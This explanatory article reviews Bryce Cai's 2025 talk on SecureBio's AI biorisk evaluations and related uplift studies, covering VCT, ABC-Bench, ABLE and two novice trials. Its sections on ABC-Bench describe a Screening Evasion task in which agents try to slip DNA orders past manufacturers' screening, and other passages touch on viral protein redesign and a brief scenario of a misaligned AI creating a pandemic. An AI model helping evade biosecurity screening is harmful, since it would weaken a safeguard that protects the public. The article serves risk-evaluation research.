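# Bryce Cai on Evaluating AI Systems for Biological Risk

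## What Bryce Cai argued in the 2025 talk

An AI-bio evaluation, or "eval", tests an AI system for biological abilities that affect the risk of serious harm. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now review the biological literature, troubleshoot an experiment and write the code that runs a laboratory robot. The same abilities could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, on purpose or by accident. AI companies and governments want to know how far these abilities go, and a few organisations write tests to find out. In a talk of a few minutes, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (2025), Bryce Cai describes how one of these organisations, SecureBio, builds its tests and reports the results so far.

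### The speaker and the occasion

Cai works on biology evaluations in SecureBio's AI team. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, lists Cai on its mentor page *Bryce Cai* as a senior research engineer and a co-author of ABC-Bench, one of the tests in the talk.

SecureBio aims to protect the world from catastrophic pandemics, natural or engineered. It says it does this by slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities, detecting outbreaks early and defending people against infection. Its AI team began because AI companies wanted help working out what their models could do in biology. Ben Mueller, the executive director, gives this history in a note to *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, an essay by Seth Donoughe, who led the team when Cai spoke. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that the major AI companies cite SecureBio's tests when they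 release models, and that several license them. These ties give the team early access to new models, but also a stake in the demand for evaluations, which is worth remembering when SecureBio interprets its own results.

Cai spoke at the San Diego Alignment Workshop, which the AI safety organisation FAR.AI held on 1 and 2 December 2025, just before the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (FAR.AI staff, 2025) reports that over 300 researchers attended and lists Cai among the short "lightning" talks of the second day. Cai therefore probably spoke on 2 December, although FAR.AI dates the talk's own page 1 December. That date is probably a day early, because the session list in FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop* also dates the first day's talks 30 November, the day before the workshop opened.

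### The basic terms

Cai was speaking to AI researchers and left most of the vocabulary unexplained.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models with each other and with humans. Evaluations can take other forms, such as a virologist questioning a model for hours about dangerous topics. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that benchmark results are the easiest to compare over time and across companies. The group looked at the documents that companies publish with their models and found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

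A raw score is hard to interpret without an expert baseline, meaning the scores of human specialists on the same tasks. The quality of the comparison depends on which specialists are chosen. For *ABC-Bench*, a paper on which Cai is a joint first author, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience and at least two years of programming in Python. They acknowledge that there is no consensus on who counts as an expert, and that other groups of experts would score differently.

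Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources, usually the internet alone. A *novice* is someone with little or no practical experience in biology, though each study draws the line differently. To measure uplift, researchers have to observe people doing tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices with access to several language models with novices who had only the internet. For example, if 10% of novices complete a task with the internet and 30% complete it with a model's help, the uplift is 20 percentage points. A model that scores very well on a benchmark on its own could still provide no uplift, because people may fail to get the knowledge out of it or may be able to find the same answer with a search engine.

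Dual-use knowledge or technology is useful both for legitimate research and for causing harm. For example, researchers use a standard method for joining pieces of DNA every day, but someone assembling a dangerous virus could use it too. Work *in silico* happens entirely on a computer, while a wet lab is a physical laboratory where people handle biological materials. Most benchmarks run in silico, and a plan that looks correct there can still fail in a wet lab.

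### Rising scores and what they leave uncertain

Near the start, Cai showed an image of a dashboard that SecureBio was developing, which included some tests written by other groups. Each line showed how frontier models, the most capable models of their time, had performed on one biology evaluation, and every line went up. In many cases models had overtaken human experts within the previous two years, and many of the tests were "pretty much saturated", meaning that models scored too high for the tests to show differences between them.

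A model can outscore experts on a test without saturating it, and the talk barely separates the two. In April 2026, SecureBio ran a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the Virology Capabilities Test, another of the tests in the talk. The model scored 52%, higher than any of the experts who had taken the test. Nearly half the marks remained, so the test could keep ranking models against each other long after it could no longer measure them against human experts. Cai did not say which tests were saturated, and the claim may well hold for others on the dashboard.

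Cai called the trend exciting for science but also a double-edged sword. If models make rare expertise common, more people could cause biological harm, deliberately or by accident. Without mitigations, models could give novices easy uplift. In the worst case, a malicious person, or an AI system whose aims conflict with human ones, could create a new pandemic. These outcomes are possibilities that depend on several steps: the model must have the knowledge, a person must be able to extract it, and that person must then be able to act on it with real materials. The dashboard provides evidence about the first step.

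Cai acknowledged this and went on to say that there is a lot of uncertainty about what models can actually do, presenting the evaluations as SecureBio's way of reducing it. Two months later, Mueller and Donoughe still called it an open question how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk.

### One capability per evaluation

Cai argued that each evaluation should measure one specific capability, such as using biological software or helping with wet-lab work. A suite of evaluations then covers the capabilities that one route to harm requires. If the threat changes, or another route becomes more relevant, the team can recombine the same evaluations into a new suite.

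The three examples in the talk follow this plan. The Virology Capabilities Test asks a model to troubleshoot a virology experiment. ABC-Bench tests agents, which are language models with tools such as a code interpreter, on biological tasks that take several steps. ABLE covers the use of specialised biological AI models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

Testing the steps separately has clear advantages. No responsible group could run a whole route to a biological weapon as a test, so the steps have to be tested separately or not at all. Separate tests also show where a model is weak, which a single pass or fail for the whole route would hide. But someone first has to decide which steps the route contains. This is threat modelling, a separate line of research that MATS's *SecureBio AI* lists among the team's projects, and a mistake in it would mean that even excellent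 tests covered the wrong steps.

Liu and colleagues go a little further than Cai did on stage. They write that if a benchmark's tasks match the steps of a pathway to harm, the results can together serve to estimate a model's ability to complete the whole pathway. How would that estimate work? Suppose a route has five steps, a model passes each of them 90% of the time, and success at one step has no bearing on success at another. Then the chance of getting through all five is

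0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, or about 59%.

At 90% success per step, a model would fail the five-step route about two times in five, even though each test looks nearly solved. To complete the route 90% of the time, it would need about 98% on every step. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises the overall rate from 59% to 77%, so a modest gain on each test can hide a large gain on the route.

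This multiplication leaves out, among other things, the steps that nobody tested. A sixth step that succeeds one time in ten would lower the 59% to about 6%. ABC-Bench has this problem because its three tasks do not cover the whole chain, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* calls the benchmark a "narrow slice" of what a person would need, with many technical and logistical barriers outside it.

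The steps may also depend on each other. The chance of completing the route rises to 90% if the model's failures all occur in the same attempts, because some problems are too hard for it, and drops to 50% if the failures never coincide. Tests that start each step afresh cannot distinguish these cases, and they miss small flaws that pass at step one but ruin step four. There is also some sign that long chains bring their own difficulties. Mueller and Donoughe report that agents on ABLE used protein-design tools effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently across a workflow of several steps.

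Retries, by contrast, raise the chance of success. With one more independent attempt at each failed step, it becomes 99% per step and about 95% for the whole route. Liu and colleagues saw something similar in the wet lab. When a model's robot script failed to compile, a human assistant passed the error message back, and the model consistently fixed the fault in a single revision. All three experiments then produced correctly assembled DNA, a better success rate than in the computer simulation. But a retry helps only if someone knows it is needed. A compilation error shows up at once and comes with an explanation, while a failed experiment with living cells may not be apparent for days and may give no hint of the cause.

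The multiplication also treats the model as if it worked alone. In practice, an experienced biologist might help it through its weakest step, and a novice might botch a step even with perfect instructions. Donoughe has since argued that measuring the model alone can mislead, because scientists and AI tools increasingly produce results together.

A benchmark score of 90% often doesn't mean a 90% success rate. ABC-Bench awards partial credit, so an agent could score 0.9 by meeting nine-tenths of the criteria every time and never finishing the task. Multiplying such scores gives a number with no clear meaning. A suite of the kind Cai described is good at finding weak steps and showing when they are no longer weak. Estimating the probability of harm would require knowing how often agents complete each task in full, how they perform on the untested steps, and how real users behave, none of which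 Cai gave in the talk.

### Do trends elsewhere carry over to biology?

Towards the end, Cai made the broader claim that trends in evaluations from other domains "seem to be lining up with bio". Anyone with a sense of where AI capabilities are heading in general could then expect much the same in biology. If this is right, a jump in programming or mathematics would be an early warning of a similar one in biology.

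Cai gave no data for this claim beyond the dashboard image, which showed only biology evaluations. The fact that both sets of scores are rising is weak evidence, because scores rise on nearly all AI benchmarks. Supporting the claim requires comparing how fast they rise. SecureBio later released a public dashboard that could allow this comparison. It covers more than three years and nine model companies, and includes a Bio Capabilities Index calculated with the same method as Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. In the announcement, SecureBio says that biology scores continue to rise but does not compare the two indices.

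The claim is more plausible for biology tasks that can be done mostly in code than for skilled bench work. Liu and colleagues note that an agent can largely complete their tasks by writing code, so progress in programming should carry over to those tasks fairly directly.

### The limits of the talk

Cai acknowledged several of these limits. Cai called the Virology Capabilities Test "pretty limited" because it is a single-turn test, in which the model answers one prompt with no follow-up. Cai then discussed what the transcript calls an "AGI agent". This is probably a slip for "AI agent", since nothing in the talk concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches people at most intellectual work.

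Cai also said that evaluations beyond human expert performance will require new tools, but did not say what they would be. Donoughe later explained that experts write the questions and check the answers, so once a model surpasses the best experts, nobody can supply the correct answers. One option is to have models predict the results of experiments that nobody has yet run, then run the experiments to check the predictions. Donoughe warns that this does not work for new ideas and theories, whose value may take years to become clear.

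Cai presented no measurement of uplift and recommended no policy. The talk compared models with experts, and Cai mentioned novice uplift only as a possibility. Cai came closest to a finding about users in saying that, on ABLE, AI models are making tools like AlphaFold easier to use, but cited no comparison of people with and without a model's help. Cai mentioned mitigations once, in the warning about what might happen without them.

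FAR.AI's written summary of the talk makes stronger claims than the talk does. It describes the laboratory checks as "confirming these capabilities translate to real-world applications", and it warns of bad actors who could create pandemic threats without PhD-level training. In the transcript, Cai says that the team validated some of the protocols in a wet lab, and does not mention PhD-level training. Another copy of the page has the same transcript but a more modest summary, which mentions only the biology benchmarks and the laboratory verification of AI-generated protocols.

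## How the tests work and what models scored

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Cai's first example, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), is a written exam in laboratory troubleshooting. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research group, developed its 322 questions with 57 virologists. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), many questions came from problems the virologists had met in their own experiments, and the question writers tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine. Each question describes a laboratory situation, often with an image, and lists several statements about it. A model earns the point only if it picks every correct statement and no wrong ones.

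This makes guessing nearly useless. Someone who marks each statement right or wrong at random has a 1 in 16 chance of earning the point when there are four statements, and a 1 in 1,024 chance when there are ten.

It also makes scores look lower than the knowledge behind them. Virologists who took the test answered questions from their own specialties, with internet access, and averaged 22.1%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a short summary of the results. The best model in the 2025 study, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%. It is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering. Suppose every question had six equally hard statements, and getting one right didn't affect the chance of getting another right. An expert who judged 78% of the statements correctly would get all six right on about 0.78⁶ ≈ 23% of questions, and a model that judged 87%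 correctly would do so on about 0.87⁶ ≈ 43%. So o3 was clearly better than the average virologist, but it didn't necessarily have twice as much knowledge.

The study also compared o3 with each expert on the questions that expert had answered, and o3 beat 94% of them. In the talk, Cai cited a weaker model, saying that GPT-4o matched the median virologist in the virologist's own narrow field. AI Frontiers' figures confirm this, showing that GPT-4o did better than 53% of the experts. Cai could have made a stronger claim, because o3's result was already more than seven months old. In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 became the second model to beat every expert in SecureBio's tests, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

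Epoch AI considers VCT substantially more informative about real risk than the two other public tests that companies use most. One of them, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), consists of textbook-like questions. In part of the other, LAB-Bench, models must find errors that the test's writers inserted into public protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. VCT is meant to test tacit knowledge, the know-how that people usually pick up at the bench and rarely write down.

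But VCT covers only the part of that know-how that fits into a written question. Before the model sees the question, someone else has already noticed that the experiment went wrong, worked out which details matter and listed the possible explanations. A person alone in a laboratory would have to do all that before asking the model anything, and then carry out the advice by hand. Cai's own criticism, that the test covers only a single exchange, is part of the same problem.

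### ABC-Bench

ABC-Bench gives an agent three tasks to carry out instead of a list of statements to judge. In Fragment Design, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join together. In Screening Evasion, it tries to get a DNA order past the checks that manufacturers use to catch dangerous sequences. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes code for a robot that joins DNA fragments. The agent can use a command line, Python and other software. A program checks its answer against fixed criteria and gives partial credit for each one met.

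Liu and colleagues ran each of eight models ten times on every task. The human experts spent 175 hours on the same tasks. They had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each one they finished. The table shows mean scores, from 0 to 1, for the experts and five of the models. The scores leave out runs in which the model refused to attempt the task, usually because of its safety training.

| | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
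|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (mean) | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (refused over half) | refused all | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | refused all | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

Models did worst on Screening Evasion. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a published method for that task, whereas the other two draw on well-documented techniques. They conclude that models apply established methods at expert level but are weaker when a problem requires a new idea.

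Liu and colleagues also report that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks. This is less impressive than it sounds, because on at least one task the median expert scored roughly zero. The published percentiles for Fragment Design place a score of 0.76 or a perfect score ahead of 11 of the 12 experts, but a score of 0.75 ahead of only seven. So one expert must have had full marks and four must have scored about 0.75, for a combined 4.0. The mean of 0.33 across all twelve experts also implies a total of about 4.0, so the other seven must have scored roughly zero.

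By the same calculation, the bottom seven of the 13 experts averaged at most 0.04 on Screening Evasion. So on both tasks, the experts split into a group that did fairly well and a slightly larger group that scored almost zero. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75 on Fragment Design, which beats only the experts in the weaker group.

Liu and colleagues found that the many specialists who failed made mistakes in both biological reasoning and programming, and they suspect that the coding format held people back. Biologists normally design DNA fragments by hand or with a dedicated tool, but here the experts had to write Python. Feedback after the first task might have led them to check their later work more carefully, but they got none. Liu and colleagues recommend that future studies let experts use their normal tools. SecureBio's own summary, *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, suggests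 that Screening Evasion may be the more relevant comparison because it depends more on biological creativity, although the split between experts appears there too.

The expert groups are also small, with 12 people on Fragment Design, 13 on Screening Evasion and nine on the robot task, so a single person moves a model's percentile by eight to eleven points. Claude Sonnet 4 beat seven of the 13 experts on Screening Evasion, and adding one expert who outscored it would have left it level with the median. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview beat every expert on two tasks and all but one on the third. No plausible change to the group would reverse that result, though better tools for the experts might narrow the gap.

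The scores published when Cai spoke were lower. In an earlier abstract, Liu and colleagues gave the top score as 53%, by xAI's Grok 3, against an expert average of 24%. In the final paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averages about 91% across the three tasks. Some of that difference may come from changes to the test. Grok 3 beat all the experts on Fragment Design in the earlier version, but even a perfect score doesn't beat them all in the final version, so either the expert group or the scoring must have changed.

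### The laboratory check

The paper describes only one kind of test for the wet-lab validation that Cai mentioned. Liu and colleagues had one model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, write the code for a real liquid-handling robot to join DNA fragments. (The earlier abstract lists the model as GPT-4o-mini-high, probably by mistake.) The human assistant passed error messages back to the model and also gave it the instructions from a commercial kit, photographs of the robot's deck and the locations of the materials. The team confirmed all three successful assemblies by sequencing the DNA.

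This shows that the code can work outside a simulator. It is still an easy case, since the kit came with control DNA meant to show that the method works. Three successes out of three also don't rule out a much lower success rate. If the true rate were only 37%, three successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The team did not test DNA from the other two tasks in the laboratory or compare the model with people doing the same work.

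### What to do with refusals

In the talk, Cai said that models matched the median expert, "at least those that don't refuse". The abstract of the final paper leaves out this qualification and says all the tested agents beat the median expert on all three tasks. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every run of Screening Evasion, and Claude Opus 4 refused over 90%. For that task, the claim can only be based on the four models with a reported score.

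Whether testers should drop refusals depends on what the score is for. Suppose a model refuses eight runs out of ten and scores 0.9 on each of the other two. Its score is 0.9 if the testers drop the refusals and (2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0) / 10 = 0.18 if they count them as zero. The higher score estimates what the model can do, which matters if someone gets around its safeguards or the developer weakens them in a later version, so a developer should use it when deciding whether the model needs safeguards. The lower score estimates what an ordinary user would get by asking once, so someone checking whether the safeguards work should use that one.

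Dropping refusals can make a score less reliable, because the remaining runs may be few and untypical. A model might answer only the versions of a task that look harmless, and these could also be the easy ones. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on ABC-Bench in April 2026, it reported scores with and without the refusals.

GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused 23% of the Screening Evasion runs, but in most of those it still submitted a partly correct answer. On one ABLE task, it stated a refusal in every run and still earned points. Counting such runs as zero understates what the user received, and dropping them leaves it out of the results. For these runs, the score of the submitted answer is the fairest measure of what reached the user.

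### ABLE and the use of biological tools

ABLE tests whether an agent can operate specialised biological AI models as part of a dual-use project to redesign a viral protein. SecureBio divides the project into one planning task and eight practical ones, such as finding a protein's structure, choosing a design tool and interpreting AlphaFold's output. Scoring is automatic. Depending on the task, software compares the answer with a reference, another model grades it against a checklist, or prediction tools estimate how good a design is. Nobody makes the protein, so a high score doesn't show that a design would work. SecureBio gives expert scores for only three of the nine tasks, so there is little basis for comparing agents with experts across the whole project.

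Cai's sentence about AI models making such tools easier to use is based on *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, a paper whose abstract is more guarded than the talk. A BAIM is a biological AI model. Three of the six leading models in the study refused every task. The other three varied in performance, and even the best were inconsistent at planning, navigating the software and applying biological knowledge when using the tools. The abstract also says that current models "can lower barriers to protein design" because they can look up information, identify suitable tools and sometimes run them. Cai's sentence summarizes that finding fairly but omits the refusals and inconsistent performance.

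In later results, GPT-5.5 did about as well on ABLE as other leading models when refusals were left out, but it refused so often on most of the tasks that SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions.

RAND, a policy research organisation, has since tested the same kind of ability with newer models. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 61 questions about which biological tool suits a given job. They asked each question both with a list of 53 tools to choose from and with no options, and ran everything three times. On the 32 questions that only described a function, such as generating protein structures, six of the seven models scored above 80% with the list, and most scored nearly as high without it.

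Every model scored lower on the other 29 questions, which set the choice within a specific and somewhat risky design project. Part of the drop came from refusals and from content filters, the separate systems that block a request or an answer, because Lee and colleagues generally counted a blocked run as a failure. But models that answered nearly everything also did worse, so refusals and filters can't explain the whole drop. The two sets contained different questions, and the second may just have been harder, so, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, the drop doesn't prove that models struggle to apply what they know to a real project.

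Running a tool is harder for agents than choosing one. In the second half of the study, agents had to run EVEscape, which predicts how viral proteins might escape the immune system, and ESM3, which designs proteins. They could do this, but most could not do it every time. They often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working unsupervised. More biological detail in the instructions helped on some tasks but not on others. On one ESM3 task, many models appeared to do worse with more detail, probably because it did not address their mistakes.

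Lee and colleagues did not check whether any of the designed proteins would function, and they describe the exercises as toy tasks. Still, their results agree with the ABLE abstract: agents can identify existing tools and often get them running, but they are unreliable on longer tasks. A different organisation wrote the tests, which gives the agreement some weight, though the two organisations are not fully independent. Lee and colleagues thank SecureBio for discussions about evaluations, and Donoughe has announced a move to RAND.

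### When models outscore every expert

Once a model beats every expert on a test, the test can no longer provide reassurance. Epoch AI argues that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is highly ambiguous. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* also treats low scores as more useful evidence, provided that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability, which they often haven't. A determined user may get more from a model than a standard test does by giving it better tools, better instructions or extra training, so SecureBio regards most scores as lower bounds. A score can also be too high if the answers have leaked into the model's training data.

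Such a test can still rank models while marks remain to be won. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, compared 27 models on eight tests and used a simple formula for how much room is left:

(model's score − experts' score) / (1 − experts' score)

A result of 0 means that the model equals the average expert, and 1 means a perfect score. For GPT-5.5 on VCT, the result is roughly (0.52 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22) ≈ 0.38, a bit more than a third of the way from the average expert to a perfect score. The realistic maximum may be lower than 1 if some of the official answers are debatable. Donoughe reports that scientists tend to overestimate how much they agree, even on topics that seem uncontroversial.

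Scores on other tests have much less room to rise. Justen found signs of saturation on three of the eight, including the biology part of WMDP. SecureBio responds to saturation by introducing a harder test before scores on the old one reach their ceiling, then running both on the same models for a while so that it can track progress without a break. It also maintains that saturated tests can remain meaningful. They could help check safeguards, for example. If a developer removes dangerous material from a model's training data, a sharp drop on a test that similar models pass easily would suggest that the removal worked.

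Results on World Class Biology, a SecureBio test of 96 open questions about very rare knowledge, suggest that harder questions may not challenge models for long. Experts score under 15% on it. GPT-5.5 scored 53%, and the older GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63% on the questions it did not refuse. SecureBio is also preparing a successor to VCT, but any test that experts write is limited by what they know.

Donoughe proposes having models predict the results of new experiments, which would avoid that limit. This would be slower and more expensive than using a question set because someone has to run the experiments. Each result could also serve as a clean test only until it appeared in a model's training data. Donoughe calls SecureBio's early work on this promising but gives no scores.

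## Whether high scores mean real help to novices

None of the scores so far measures uplift, because they come from models working alone. A study of uplift needs people who attempt a task with a model's help, a comparison group who attempt it without that help, and a clear standard for success.

Two studies from February 2026 meet these conditions. Both compared novices given language models from mid-2025 with novices who had only the internet. In one, participants worked at a computer, and the models helped them a great deal. In the other, they worked in a laboratory, and the models made no clear difference to how many finished.

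### Novices at a computer

Researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio ran the computer study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which Cai co-authored. The study covers 57 novices and eight benchmarks, including VCT, ABC-Bench and World Class Biology. Novices in the AI condition could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers. The other novices could search the internet but had to avoid AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results.

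The first cohort was ten people, most with backgrounds outside science such as English, film or communications. They answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. The second cohort was 47 people who had a background in science or engineering and could program in Python. They did the longer coding tasks, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one condition.

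Alternating compares each person with themselves, so differences in ability matter less. But it also means the same ten people produced the results on six of the eight benchmarks. The coding groups were small too. About 15 people did each task, or seven or eight per condition if the split was even.

On VCT, novices with models averaged 0.277, while novices with only the internet averaged 0.051. Guessing would score about 0.06 on the shortest VCT questions, so up to 90 minutes of searching helped the internet-only group little. The novices with models also beat the expert average of 0.222, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so some of the novices' lead may come from the extra time.

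The largest gap was on ABC-Bench's Fragment Design task, where novices scored 0.778 with models and 0.167 without. Novices with models also did better on the robot task. Both groups scored zero on Screening Evasion, the hardest of the three tasks for models working alone.

Long-Form Virology, a design task of up to 13 hours, was the only benchmark without a gain. Novices scored 0.534 with models and 0.582 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Everyone received the published paper that the task is based on and had up to two hours to study it. The researchers suspect that this removed the hard part of the task, because nobody needed a model to find the right source. If they are correct, much of the uplift on the other benchmarks came from finding information. But this explanation is a guess made after the fact, and models may instead help less on long tasks.

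### Models did better without the novices

Novices using models often scored lower than the models did alone. On a test of molecular biology techniques, the best model scored 0.492 alone, while novices with models scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 0.605 and 0.422. So the novices could have gotten better answers from the models than the ones they submitted.

The assisted novices may have trusted the models too little. The researchers found that greater deference to the models went with higher scores, and that about 83% of assisted participants tried to verify what a model told them. (That percentage is consistent with a total of 77, but the study had only 57 people, so it probably counts some people more than once.) Checking is sensible, but a novice who can't judge an answer may replace a correct one with a wrong one. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. When assisted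 novices reported being 100% sure, their average score was only about 0.45.

By contrast, assisted novices outscored the best model alone, 0.278 to 0.211, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. This result deserves little weight because a few participants found the exact questions online and the researchers stopped collecting data on that benchmark early.

### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

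The study's headline is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate. This figure is an odds ratio, which is not the same as a ratio of accuracies. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

odds = p / (1 − p)

After statistical adjustment, novices without models were correct about 5% of the time, which is odds of 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053. Multiplying these odds by 4.16 gives about 0.219, or an accuracy of 0.219 / 1.219 ≈ 18%. The paper reports "over 17%", which is consistent with this result if the 5% is rounded. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 17 / 5 = 3.4.

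The gap between 3.4 and 4.16 is modest here because both accuracies are low, but it grows much wider at higher accuracies. If novices had been right half the time without models, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have raised their accuracy to 81%, only 1.6 times as high.

The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87. From a baseline accuracy of 5%, that corresponds to an accuracy of about 12% to 27% with models. Even the low end is a substantial gain, but at the adjusted accuracy of 17%, assisted novices still got about five in six answers wrong.

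### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the laboratory study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of the participants, 77 could use language models as well as the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

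The participants worked on five tasks that resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used does not cause disease. They had safety training but no technical instruction, and could retry as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. Before the trial, the researchers chose as their main outcome the number of people who would complete a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

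The table shows how many people in each group succeeded. The counts for individual tasks follow from the rates, differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues publish.

| | With language models (77) | Internet only (76) |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (measuring small volumes of liquid) | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Cell culture | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) |
| DNA assembly | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
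| RNA measurement | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| Core sequence | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

Four people with language models completed the core sequence, compared with five people without them. Two more finishers in the first group would have reversed the order, so the small deficit is not by itself evidence that the models hindered people.

The cell culture results are the strongest evidence for a real effect. The difference has a P value of 0.059, meaning that if models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 6% of the time. That narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold, even with a one-sided test, which counts only an advantage for the group with models. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider: 79.7% of those with models succeeded, against 62.5% of those without, with a P value of 0.025. But excluding people who dropped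 out weakens the protection random assignment gives against other differences between the groups. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes a chance finding more likely. The group with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and with fewer attempts, which makes a real benefit more plausible.

### Progress short of the finish

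Counting only the people who finish a task makes no distinction between someone who failed at the last step and someone who never started, so Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into smaller steps and measured how far each person got. The group with language models was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps. In a statistical model, the probability that language models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

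The count of 21 is weaker evidence than it seems because the 22 comparisons are far from independent. Nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones, so a group that starts ahead will tend to stay ahead. One of the steps was just reporting that work had begun. In the DNA task, people with models submitted their first request for materials sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. The models helped people get started, which is somewhat useful to a novice who doesn't know where to begin, but in this task they did not help people choose correctly.

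Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. Given the data and the assumptions of their statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). That range includes a moderate reduction in success, no effect and a large increase, but the estimated probability of some increase is about 85%.

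This estimate came after the main result, so it is weaker evidence than an analysis planned in advance. It also depends on sharing information between tasks. For the core sequence, the pooled model estimates a benefit of 1.32 times, even though the group with language models had the lower completion rate, because better results on the other tasks pull the estimate up. This pooling is reasonable if language models help similarly across the tasks, but misleading if they help with cell culture and not with DNA assembly.

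### Why the trial does not show zero uplift

A study's power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Power depends heavily on how many people succeed. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and 150 people would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted lower rates, 12% without models and 27% with them, but the actual rates were lower still. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds.

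The internet group's completion rate was 6.6%. Doubling the odds would raise it to about 12%, or nine or ten finishers among 77 people. A trial of this size would miss such an effect nearly two-thirds of the time. So the trial might well have produced a similar result even if models nearly doubled the number of novices who finish.

The trial is more informative about very large effects. If language models had multiplied the odds of completing the core sequence by 4.16, as they did the odds of a correct answer in the computer study, the completion rate would have been about 23%, or roughly 17 people, but only four finished. The upper end of the trial's confidence interval for the core sequence corresponds to a completion rate of about 17%. The two studies used different tasks, so there is no reason to expect the same odds ratio in both. Still, any uplift from mid-2025 models was probably much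 smaller in the laboratory than at a computer.

### Why the help did not carry over

Hong and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap. One is that the work takes hands-on skill, and a written answer can't easily convey how to keep a sample free of contamination or what healthy cells look like. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done.

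Yet the results by task don't fit this explanation very well. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. DNA assembly, which depended more on planning, went much worse. Participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and materials, and the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials.

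A novice has little chance of noticing such a mistake and may spend days acting on it, while an expert can reject a bad suggestion or ask a sharper follow-up question. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The participants who had models seem to have noticed eventually. Between the second and eighth weeks, they came to think that the models helped them less, while participants without models came to think that models would have helped them more.

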